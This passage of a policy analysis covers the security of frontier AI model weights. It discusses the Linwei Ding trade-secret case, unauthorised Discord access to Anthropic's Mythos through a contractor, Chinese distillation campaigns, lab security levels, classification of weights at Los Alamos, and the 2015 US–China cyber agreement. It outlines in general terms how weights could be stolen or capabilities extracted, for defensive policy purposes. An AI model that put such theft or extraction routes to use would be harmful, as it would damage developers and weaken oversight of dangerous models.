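Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500.

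The sentence was harsher than the official guidelines, which suggested six months at most, but light compared with sentences for stealing government secrets. Nghia Pho got 66 months for taking classified NSA files home, though he was not accused of selling them. Judges can also punish theft from a company severely, as when Peter Williams got more than seven years for stealing a private contractor's hacking tools. Still, the lighter sentence sets a fairly encouraging precedent for someone tempted to steal an AI company's secrets.

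On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms tied to Ding: Zhisuan, a start-up programme called MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

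### Intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic

The intruder who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 also took information rather than model weights. The New York Times reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and that executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. That belief was one of their reasons for not telling the FBI, which is odd because the FBI is better placed than a software company to judge whether a hacker works for a foreign state.

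In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of what it could do for hackers. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would share the model with selected organisations for defensive work, a little over 40 according to Tech Brew (2026). Members of a private group on the messaging service Discord were using it the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that they gained access partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor.

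The group collects information about unreleased AI models. It kept using Mythos regularly until Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. According to The Next Web, the group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the problem had spread to its own systems. Anthropic's wording suggests it learned of the intrusion from journalists, though it may have known earlier.

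None of these reports mentions stolen weights. The chat group could use Mythos only on somebody else's computers, so Anthropic could cut the group off once the company found the account.

But the intruders seem to have been hobbyists, near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers, and they got into one of the most closely restricted AI models in the world on its first day. They used a contractor's access, as OPM's intruder had twelve years before. A foreign service could have used the same route and, unlike these intruders, would have been unlikely to tell Bloomberg. Restricting a model to 40 organisations means relying on the security of all 40 and of their contractors.

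### What the companies promise

The big developers publish policies on how they'll protect dangerous models, but the policies aren't easy to compare with one another or with RAND's security levels.

- **Anthropic** said in May 2025 that it had put stricter protections around its newest model. They included approval from two people for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the machines that held them. Anthropic aimed them mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for states, which puts the target near SL3. It fell a little short, because Anthropic's policy made an exception for sophisticated insiders and SL3 is meant to stop most insiders.
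- **Google DeepMind**, Google's AI laboratory, used RAND's scale directly in its 2025 framework. It recommended about SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to people building weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It presented these as minimum levels for the whole industry.
- **OpenAI** listed the kinds of control it would use for highly capable models in its 2025 framework, such as access restrictions, monitoring and independent audits, but it didn't tie them to a RAND level.

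Companies revise these documents often and can easily weaken them. The policies also describe only what a company intends to do, and OPM had policies too when it was breached. None of the three companies promised in 2025 to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state, which SL5 requires. They were honest not to promise this, since RAND thought nobody could yet do it.

### What outsiders think

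Lisa Thiergart helps lead a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make SL5 possible for American AI companies. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that nobody publishes this information and that the estimate was her own.

This is probably still the best public estimate. Thiergart deals with the companies' security staff, and although her task force has some interest in making the gap look large, her figure is less alarming than one might expect. Its main weakness is that it is about a year and a half old, and the companies have had good reason to improve since then.

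She also said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. This seems more worrying than any of the figures, because a cap on traffic out of the data centre can't protect a copy that has already left it.

Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, made a much stronger claim in 2025: that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Its evidence came largely from interviews with people from the labs and from national security, many of them unnamed, so outsiders can't check the most important parts.

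The claim is plausible if "penetrated" means that China has an informant or a foothold somewhere in each company. State hackers broke into Microsoft repeatedly and spent months inside FireEye, a cybersecurity company. The AI companies employ thousands of people and can't investigate them as a government could. But an informant in the sales department or access to office email wouldn't by itself give China the weights, and Gladstone's evidence doesn't establish that China has a copy. The public evidence doesn't justify "almost certainly", although someone with access to classified reports might reasonably be more confident.

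Differences in security between companies may matter more than the average. Several companies have models of roughly similar ability, so a foreign intelligence service that wants a frontier model can target the one that is easiest to steal from. A state lab with a comparable model would therefore add little risk if it were only as secure as the weakest of these companies. It would need much better security if its model were more capable than theirs, or if it kept versions with the safeguards removed.

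### Distillation at industrial scale

The best-documented foreign campaigns against AI companies have relied on distillation rather than break-ins. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation to copy the abilities of American models. MeriTalk lists the six companies they named as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

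A distilled copy's abilities depend on its size and on which questions the developer asked the stronger model. Training on answers to programming questions, for example, gives the copy some of the stronger model's programming skill, and the developer doesn't have to find out how the original company taught that skill.

Distillation is hard to stop because each exchange looks normal. Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges average roughly a thousand tokens each, about the length of an ordinary question with a thorough answer. The agencies said the companies also spread their activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators that resell access to many models, so no single firm saw the whole pattern.

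The agencies advised AI companies to watch for unusual prompts and accounts and to share what they find. They also suggested that a company that suspects distillation subtly alter its answers, so that any model trained on them turns out worse. This could work, but an honest customer whom the company suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and might never learn why.

Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, quotes the agencies' description of the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They thought the government was likely aware of the activity, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. China has repeatedly denied stealing intellectual property. Its commerce ministry did so again in October, in response to the sanctions over Ding rather than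 the distillation warning.

These campaigns are also some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the most pessimistic reading of Gladstone's claim. If Chinese companies already had the stolen weights of Claude or GPT, they would have much less need to query the models millions of times. An intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, much as Soviet intelligence kept its documents from most of the Soviet bomb scientists, and stolen weights go out of date whenever a company releases a new model. But it would be strange for all six companies to go to this trouble if they could easily get the weights.

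A state lab that sold no access to the public would largely close this route because it would have few users to monitor. A lab with a few hundred known researchers could notice that one of them was asking a million questions. A company with millions of customers has to find the same pattern among all of them, and it can't ban heavy users as a class because they are often its best customers. Limiting the state lab's outgoing traffic would hardly help. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a two-terabyte weights file would take 185 days to leave, but ten billion tokens of plain text, which take up about 40 gigabytes, would take less than four.

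Even a few outside users would weaken this protection. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small, selected group, and people it hadn't approved still used it.

### Former spies before Congress

Three congressional hearings in 2026 dealt with theft from American technology companies. At the most relevant one, held by the House Intelligence Committee in July, former officials said that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

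Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in April that the government treats state-backed theft as a corporate compliance matter and leaves companies mostly to cope by themselves. He argued that nobody would expect companies to pay for their own defence against a foreign army on American soil, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*.

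According to the news report *US warns China stealing AI secrets*, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that distillation lets Chinese firms "leapfrog" years of costly research. He also called for closer cooperation between government and industry.

The witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they come from similar careers and probably rely on similar sources. They also tended to overstate. Lyons told senators that the Google engineer, Ding, had used stolen technology to build a company. Ding did found one and boasted to investors about copying Google's platform, but his lawyers argued at trial that there was no evidence he had commercialised the material, and they now describe the company as defunct.

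The complaint seems right. Google had to find Ding's uploads on its own, and the FBI got involved afterwards. A state lab could expect help sooner, because protecting government secrets from foreign spies is already part of the intelligence agencies' job. How much that would help depends on how well the agencies detect spies. They missed the SolarWinds hackers on nine federal networks until a private firm found them.

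### What companies do well and badly

The leading AI companies can hire excellent security engineers because they pay salaries no government pay scale could match. A company that runs its own systems can also change them quickly. Google could require two-factor login for all its staff and design its own chips and data-centre software, whereas OPM spent years failing to get its programme offices to follow a White House rule. Once Google understood what Ding had done, it immediately cut off his access, and the FBI searched for evidence on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight to Beijing.

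These strengths belong mostly to the richest firms. Much like a civilian agency, a younger AI company may rent its computers, buy its office software and hire contractors, which exposes it to weaknesses in those suppliers.

Commercial pressure discourages AI companies from tightening security. A company has to serve its models to customers, give partners early access and release the next model before its rivals do. Any security measure that slows researchers makes this harder. Thiergart thinks that splitting up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few of their engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert. A state lab with no customers would have less to lose by slowing down, but a government that built one because it feared falling behind a rival might be in just as much of a hurry.

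Companies are weakest at vetting staff. Ding never told Google that he was running a company in China, and Google found out only because he had spoken at an investor conference. An employer that requires security clearances can make its staff report their foreign travel and business interests, and it can check their answers against records that companies are not allowed to see. Ding probably could not have gotten a clearance, because the United States normally gives them only to its own citizens.

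A citizenship requirement would also exclude many honest researchers. Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of the technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, that some of them may be irreplaceable, and that the clearance process is too slow for the industry. A state lab would struggle to vet its staff more strictly than Google while hiring from the same pool of researchers.

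## Classification, and the OpenAI weights held at Los Alamos

A state lab that put its weights on a classified network would have to vet its staff strictly, but it would gain other protections, such as guarded rooms and harsher criminal penalties. The closest existing example is at Los Alamos, where the government supercomputer Venado runs a copy of OpenAI's o3 model. The precedent is partial because OpenAI trained the model and the government only hosts it, but it is probably the best-documented case of a company's frontier weights on a government's own classified computer.

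### o3 on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

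By 28 August the machine had moved and was running o3, according to a second announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) is almost identical to that announcement but refers only to "o-series" models.

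Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, reports that OpenAI brought the weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. The article doesn't identify its source for this, and its reporter, Joshua Keating, didn't visit the laboratory until January 2026. The official announcements don't mention briefcases, and nobody who took part seems to have confirmed the story publicly. It is plausible, since couriers are an ordinary way to move secret material. But even if it is true, it covers only the delivery, not how the laboratory has protected the weights since.

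The laboratory's August announcement implies that Venado moved to the classified network before it began running o3. Vox, however, puts the move in August, about three months after the weights arrived. If Vox is right, the weights of a model that OpenAI had released only in April may have spent the summer on a less protected network.

Scientists at all three laboratories can use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it. The number of users is not public, but the model clearly serves a large research community. OpenAI also said that some of its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

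### What the public doesn't know

The announcements include no details of how Los Alamos protects the weights, such as who can copy the file, whether copying needs a second person's approval, or whether anything limits the traffic leaving the machine. It is also unclear whether OpenAI can demand its copy back or check that the laboratory has destroyed it. The laboratory has good reason not to publish such details, but without them outsiders cannot place Venado on RAND's scale of security levels.

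According to the Vox article, some of Los Alamos's nuclear data is so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on magnetic tapes, which a robot fetches and reads, instead of on an accessible network. A lab could keep spare copies of its weights this way, but not a working model, because the weights have to be in the memory of the machines that run it.

Venado also holds only one copy of o3. OpenAI needed others on ordinary commercial systems to serve its customers. A foreign service could target whichever copy was easier to steal, so security at Los Alamos did little to protect the model as a whole. A state lab's model would have no commercial copies, so its safety would depend entirely on the lab. The lack of any known theft from Venado is therefore weak evidence that a state lab would be safe, especially since o3 is now well behind the frontier and worth much less to a thief.

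It is unclear how many other governments hold weights like these. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't seem to have announced that it holds the weights of any private frontier model. Its published work suggests that developers usually give it access to models running on the developers' own systems. If so, an intruder at the institute would find test results and login details, but not the weights. Login details are still worth protecting, because outsiders have used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos.

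### When the government can classify weights

American officials classify most secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. They may classify a piece of information only if it passes four tests:

1. The official making the decision has been given the authority to classify.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
3. The information belongs to one of the order's categories, which include weapons, intelligence work and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
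4. The official finds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its release would be expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

Weights that a state lab trained would easily pass the second test, and those of a frontier model would probably pass the other three. But an official has to decide to classify them, and until then the weights could be on an ordinary network. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, so a small experimental model might have to stay unclassified.

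A company's weights usually fail the second test, because the company trained them with its own money for its own customers. The o3 weights probably fail it too, even on Venado. Operators of a classified network normally have to treat any connected drive as classified until someone has reviewed its contents, so the Los Alamos copy should still get much the same protection as classified information. OpenAI can lawfully keep its own copy of the same weights in an ordinary data centre.

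Congress could try to extend classification to private AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect American courts to treat a ban on publishing private research as a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. Courts allow this only if the speech would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think weights would be easier to restrict, because the constitutional protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. That would suit a policy aimed mainly at preventing the theft of weights, though either restriction would need a new law.

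### Secret from birth

Nuclear weapons information, by contrast, is Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this applies even when a company or a student works out the information independently from public sources.

They illustrate the rule with the case of *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned in 1979 to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public information and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and a judge temporarily blocked it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

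A language model also combines facts from many public sources, so the same argument might apply to it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear weapons information that users could extract. If filters reliably stop the model from revealing that information, perhaps only the blocked answers would be secret. No court seems to have ruled on this, and it is unclear how a judge would decide which of a trillion weights contained the secret information.

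If that reading is correct, a state safety lab would be unusually likely to hold Restricted Data. Its researchers would want versions of a model without filters to see what it can do, and those are the versions whose weights might count as secret. The lab would also have to treat a model as Restricted Data if it trained the model on weapons files. Vox says AI at Los Alamos is now trained on results from past US nuclear tests, but it doesn't say whether anyone has used them to retrain o3.

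Restricted Data would cover only part of the problem, however. Many dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a virus, have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The government would need the executive order to cover those.

### Stricter and weaker rules

A special access programme adds restrictions to information that is already classified. Only a few senior officials, including the secretaries of defence and energy, can create one, and they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules aren't enough. Each programme has a list of the people allowed in, which under the order should be reasonably small. This would suit model weights well, because a lab could put a dozen engineers on the list for the raw file and let hundreds of other cleared researchers use the model without being able to copy it.

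Controlled unclassified information has much weaker protections. It covers unclassified material that some law or policy still requires the government to protect, such as personal records or export-controlled technology. People need a lawful government purpose to see it but not a clearance, and an office or server with ordinary access controls is usually enough to store it. Staff who handle it carelessly are more likely to be disciplined than imprisoned, unless another law makes the disclosure a crime. No category seems to have been written for model weights, so a lab might have to use one meant for something else.

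In May 2024, for example, Sandia gave its staff SandiaAI Chat, a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia Lab News reports that the laboratory set up its own copy of the service inside Microsoft's commercial cloud. This is more private than an ordinary ChatGPT account, but it still depends on Microsoft's security, which failed in 2023.

For the three lab designs, the rules would probably work out as follows:

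| Design | Rules for the weights | Who could handle the raw file |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency on unclassified networks | Controlled unclassified information at most | Staff with a work reason; no clearance needed |
| Contractor-run national laboratory | The executive order or Restricted Data on the secret side; weaker rules on the open side | Cleared staff for secret models, a wider group for the rest |
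| Fully classified programme | The executive order, perhaps with a special access programme; Restricted Data where it applies | A short list of cleared people |

A private company, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos, but this makes little legal difference because anything it makes under its contract is made for the government. The civilian agency has a more serious problem. If it trained a model that turned out to be dangerous enough to classify, it could not lawfully keep the weights on its own network. It would have to move them to another organization's computers or quickly build a secure site, and the weights would be badly protected in the meantime.

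### What a thief would face

Classifying a file as Secret protects it only through the handling rules that come with the label. Those rules are most effective against hackers abroad, who can't reach a classified network from the internet.

The thief could try to get into the building instead. Agencies keep their most sensitive material in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. AI Frontiers describes SCIFs as having thick concrete walls, armed guards and areas where nobody may carry a phone, USB drive or fitness tracker. The walls make it harder to pick up the signals that computers give off. The ban on drives matters most for weights, because an insider could otherwise carry them out on one.

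Private companies can also run computers in these rooms. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, will run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres with the defence contractor Leidos. A state lab could therefore rent secure space instead of building it, but it would have to trust two more companies.

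If neither hacking nor burglary works, the thief needs someone inside, and everyone inside has passed stricter vetting than Ding faced at Google.

The last deterrent is prison. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each count of unlawfully keeping or leaking national defence information, and up to life, or in some cases death, for giving it to a foreign government. Someone who steals a company's trade secrets to benefit a foreign government faces at most 15 years per count, or ten if prosecutors can't prove the foreign link.

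Prosecutors also have less to prove when the material is classified. They convicted Harold Martin and Nghia Pho just for keeping it, whereas the espionage verdict against Ding was thrown out for lack of proof about his intentions. An employee caught with classified weights at home could be convicted on the same basis as Martin. The threat of prosecution might discourage an engineer in California, but it would do very little to deter an intelligence officer who never leaves Beijing.

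### How the file could still get out

Classification restricts who has access, but it can do little to stop theft by the people who need that access. The NSA and the CIA both lost secrets to their own cleared staff. A short access list reduces the number of possible thieves, but it also makes each person on it worth years of a foreign service's effort, if the service can find out who they are.

Classified networks also need approved ways to move files in and out, because researchers have to bring in data and software and will eventually want to take out results. If the Vox story is true, OpenAI's weights reached Venado through such a transfer, carried in a briefcase, and someone could carry a copy out as easily. A lab could approve incoming files quickly but require a slower, two-person inspection of anything large going out.

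Federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the weights, makes this much harder. The three weapons laboratories recently used it to build a prototype language model together. In each round, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, the laboratories send one another their updated weights, average them into a single model and start again. They signed one agreement to cover all these transfers. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the nuclear weapons agency's simulation programme, says that the agency will need to train and retrain models on its classified data.

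The prototype isn't a frontier model, but it shows that government laboratories are already training their own models. The method protects each laboratory's data by keeping it on site, but it exposes the weights by routinely sending them around the country. A cap on outgoing traffic tight enough to slow a thief would make this method impossible for a large model. The sites would need a fast link, and an intruder who got onto it could take the model in hours. Encryption would help against someone intercepting the traffic, but not against someone at either end. A lab that treats weights as its main secret should probably train them in one place.

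Slow software updates are another weakness. Delaying updates gives some protection against tampered ones, but it leaves known flaws unpatched for anyone who gets in to exploit, including a cleared employee who is authorized for one part of the network and wants to reach another.

A test in 2026 suggests that there are many such flaws. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in sensitive and secure US government computer systems. Senator Mark Warner went further at a hearing in June, saying, and citing the head of the NSA, that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours".

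Warner's version is second-hand, and the unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press claimed less. Finding a weakness is easier than exploiting it, and the testers presumably started with a connection that a foreign hacker wouldn't have. The test suggests that air-gapped networks are fragile once someone is inside, but it doesn't show that air gaps fail. That fragility would be a problem for a state safety lab, because its researchers would have clearances, a connection to the network and, quite possibly, a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

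### Who could work there

Hiring for classified work is slow. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI study of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, says that a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information can take from six months to more than a year. Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A researcher who applies to a classified lab when a model is released might not start work until a newer model has replaced it.

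The study is about emergencies. A permanent lab would suffer less from these delays because it could start vetting people before it needed them and give them unclassified work while they waited. It can't do much about the other limits. The citizenship rule excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the country. Past drug use rules out some of the rest or discourages them from applying, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this matters especially in places like Silicon Valley. Many AI researchers also own shares or options in their employers, which can conflict with federal ethics rules, so a senior researcher might have to sell a valuable stake to take a job at a government salary.

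These limits could hurt security as well as research. A lab that can't hire enough good engineers may end up with badly configured servers despite its physical security. The government already has few AI specialists, and its expert teams are small and overstretched, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Companies also face some nationality limits. In June 2026 the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and Blaze News reports that the company temporarily disabled the model as a result. But those restrictions applied to particular models, while a classified lab would exclude most foreigners from the start, including many who have spent their careers on AI safety.

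### Results that outsiders can't check

A safety lab has to find out how dangerous models are and convince other people of what it finds. Secrecy makes convincing them much harder. If a classified lab announced that a common training method makes models deceive their users, companies would want to see the experiments before they gave up the method. If it announced that a model was safe, the public would have to take the government's word for it. Los Alamos wouldn't let Vox's reporter question o3, even though anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use the model at the time.

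The Venado case shows that classification can also disrupt other research. The computer had been used to study new materials, disease treatments and the energy grid, and Vox reports that moving it to the secure network cut off a number of ongoing projects. The laboratory responded by planning two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret science, which is a sensible solution for an institution that can afford both.

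A safety lab could divide its work similarly. It could classify the weights of its most capable models and publish its methods, along with results from smaller models that anyone can download and test. Outside researchers could then repeat most of the experiments, but they couldn't check whether the findings hold for the secret models, which worry people most. The lab could invite a few cleared outsiders to do that, but they would have gone through the same vetting, couldn't publish everything they saw and might want to be invited back.

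The executive order doesn't require a government to classify everything its lab produces, so a lot depends on how officials use their discretion. They can get into trouble for releasing something dangerous but rarely for keeping something harmless secret. A lab that wanted to publish would probably need written rules from the start about which findings stay open.

### The less protected systems around the lab

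A laboratory's classified work relies on many unclassified systems. Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues in the center's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that the laboratories' work with AI companies gives hackers more places to attack. Classified nuclear systems remain on closed networks, though he doubts that even these are immune. But researchers often prepare data, run scientific models and share files on less restricted systems, including commercial clouds.

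Wentz expects attackers to turn to the easier systems around the classified ones as the classified ones get harder to enter. The Trump administration planned an American Science Cloud, which would let government, industry and universities share the national laboratories' data. Each new member would give intruders another way in, and a thief could take valuable data from a company without breaking into the laboratory's systems. Wentz points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach its targets' data. He also thinks an intrusion near nuclear systems could provoke a dangerous overreaction.

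His argument is general, and he doesn't describe any theft of AI data from a national laboratory. But it fits the known cases well, including both breaches of the nuclear weapons agency. Even a laboratory with excellent security can lose whatever it has shared with a partner that has poor security.

How much this endangers weights depends on where they have been stored. Los Alamos put a finished model on Venado, so the company's own systems were the obvious weak point. A state lab that trained a model on an open cluster and then moved it to a classified network would have a similar problem. An intruder could copy the weights before the move, or take one of the checkpoints, the intermediate copies that developers save during training. The last checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model. To prevent this, the lab would have to train on the classified network from the start and delete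 the weights from every other system they had passed through.

CSIS wants strict checks on everyone who joins the science cloud, and it wants the most sensitive data kept at the laboratories. It also wants Congress to renew the law that protects companies when they share information with the government about hacking. Its plan doesn't estimate the cost of these measures, but money is available in principle. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI work with industry, and Vox reports that a later programme, the Genesis Mission, has $320 million. In Scientific American, Scoles reports a suggestion that the department spend some of the Genesis money on cybersecurity, so that hackers can't steal the breakthroughs the programme pays for.

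## The 2015 US–China agreement and the appeal of state-owned weights

Who owns model weights may affect how much a foreign intelligence service wants to steal them and what it risks by trying. Governments usually treat spying on each other differently from commercial espionage, in which a state spies on companies to benefit its own industry. The United States and China made this distinction in an agreement in September 2015.

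### What Obama and Xi promised

In the years before the agreement, Chinese hackers stole trade secrets from American companies on a huge scale. *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by Segal and Laskai, describes the US response. The US government charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 it was reportedly ready to sanction state-owned Chinese companies and senior officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent a high-ranking party official to negotiate.

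The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the summit lists the terms. Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each would help the other investigate hackers on its own territory. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and there would be a hotline for disputes.

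This promise covers only theft by computer, so a spy who paid an employee to smuggle out a drive might not break it. It also depends on intent. A foreign intelligence service that stole a company's model to study its military uses could deny any commercial purpose, even if a company in its own country later received a copy. Prosecutors couldn't prove Linwei Ding's intent to the judge's satisfaction, and another government's intent would be even harder to prove.

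The agreement also has no stated penalties. Four days after the announcement, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a U.S. Senate hearing that he had seen none in the terms, though he thought the threat of sanctions was implied. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, said the agreement wasn't a treaty and called it a "confidence-building measure".

The agreement's largest omission is spying on governments. In remarks published by the Obama administration (2015), the president said that the United States did not engage in economic espionage by computer for commercial gain. He made no such claim about other kinds of espionage. At the hearing, Clapper said he didn't believe the two countries had agreed "to stop spying on each other".

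### Hayden and Clapper on OPM

The theft of OPM's files became public less than four months before the summit, and the agreement would not have forbidden it. Several of the people with the most reason to be angry about the theft did not think China had done anything unusual.

Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, called the OPM breach "legitimate state espionage" in a column for The Washington Times (2015). He blamed China for robbing American companies, which he considered an unfair fight between a state and a private firm. But OPM was a government agency holding information that mattered to national security, and he thought the shame belonged to the Americans who had failed to protect it. Wittes (2015), in *Michael Hayden*, quotes him as saying that, given a chance at the equivalent Chinese records, he would have "launched the star fleet".

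Clapper, still in office, had to be more careful but said much the same. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he told a conference in June 2015, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*. He added that the United States wouldn't have hesitated either. At the Senate hearing in September, he cited the saying that people who live in glass houses shouldn't throw stones. Senator John McCain, who chaired the hearing, asked whether that made it okay for China to steal America's most important secrets, and called the idea "astounding". Clapper answered that he hadn't said it was a good thing, only that both nations did it.

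Other officials drew the same line less openly. The lawyers Kohne and Turetsky (2015) noted in *OPM and Where The Lines Are* that Vice President Joe Biden and the treasury secretary both criticised the theft of business secrets that June, just after the OPM breach, when one might have expected them to talk about OPM. The administration may simply not have wanted to accuse China in public, but the lawyers thought Clapper's remarks pointed to a real distinction between stealing business secrets and spying on governments.

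By this reasoning, state ownership makes weights a more acceptable target for espionage. A state lab's model would belong to a government, and a rival could plausibly say that its security depended on knowing what the model could do. If the weights were stolen, Hayden would presumably blame the lab for failing to protect them.

The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the weights of private companies are already in a grey area. Segal and Laskai point out that the agreement might not cover attacks on defence contractors, or on firms whose technology has both civilian and military uses, since a state could have security reasons for such attacks. Clapper read the promise more broadly, telling senators that it also ruled out theft to help China's defence industries. Frontier models have military uses on almost any definition. Nuclear weapons scientists use OpenAI's o3 on Venado, so a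 Chinese official could easily have cited a security reason for stealing o3.

Governments also might not react to stolen weights as they did to stolen personnel files. American leaders took Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project seriously, even though it was one government spying on another. Hayden and Clapper were talking about records that help a foreign service find and recruit people, whereas a thief can use a stolen model directly.

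### Whether the promise held

If China never kept its promise about companies, a state lab would lose nothing by not being covered by it. American officials doubted the promise from the start. When McCain asked Clapper at the hearing whether he was optimistic, Clapper said "No." At his next annual threat briefing, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *DNI*, Clapper said it "remains to be seen" whether the promise would reduce China's economic espionage.

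Network compromises by the Chinese groups that the security company FireEye tracked fell from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But Segal and Laskai note that the decline seems to have begun before the agreement. China was bringing its army's hackers under tighter central control at the time, which may have mattered as much as American pressure. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become better at hiding.

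In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. Bloomberg quoted him as saying that China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year. His remarks describe a partial and temporary improvement, which is more than Clapper expected.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of Chinese hacking. One is that Beijing never meant to stop. It moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, and took diplomatic credit for the lull. The other is that China kept its promise while relations were good and lost interest when the United States began to restrict its companies and impose tariffs on its exports. Chinese attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast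 Asia, increased in 2015 while attacks on the United States fell, which supports the second explanation.

Under either explanation, the 2015 promise is unlikely to protect a company's weights now. The United States is imposing sanctions over Ding's theft and accusing Chinese firms of distilling American models, so China has little goodwill to preserve by not stealing from American AI companies. A state lab would therefore lose very little protection by not being a company.

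Ownership could still affect what happens after a theft. The United States can punish a firm that profits from stolen trade secrets, as it did with the five companies tied to Ding. After the OPM breach, Senator Kelly Ayotte complained at the hearing that no one was saying what they would do about it. No company is known to have profited from OPM's files, so there was no obvious firm to punish. It would be about as hard to retaliate against an intelligence service that stole a state lab's model and kept it for its own use.

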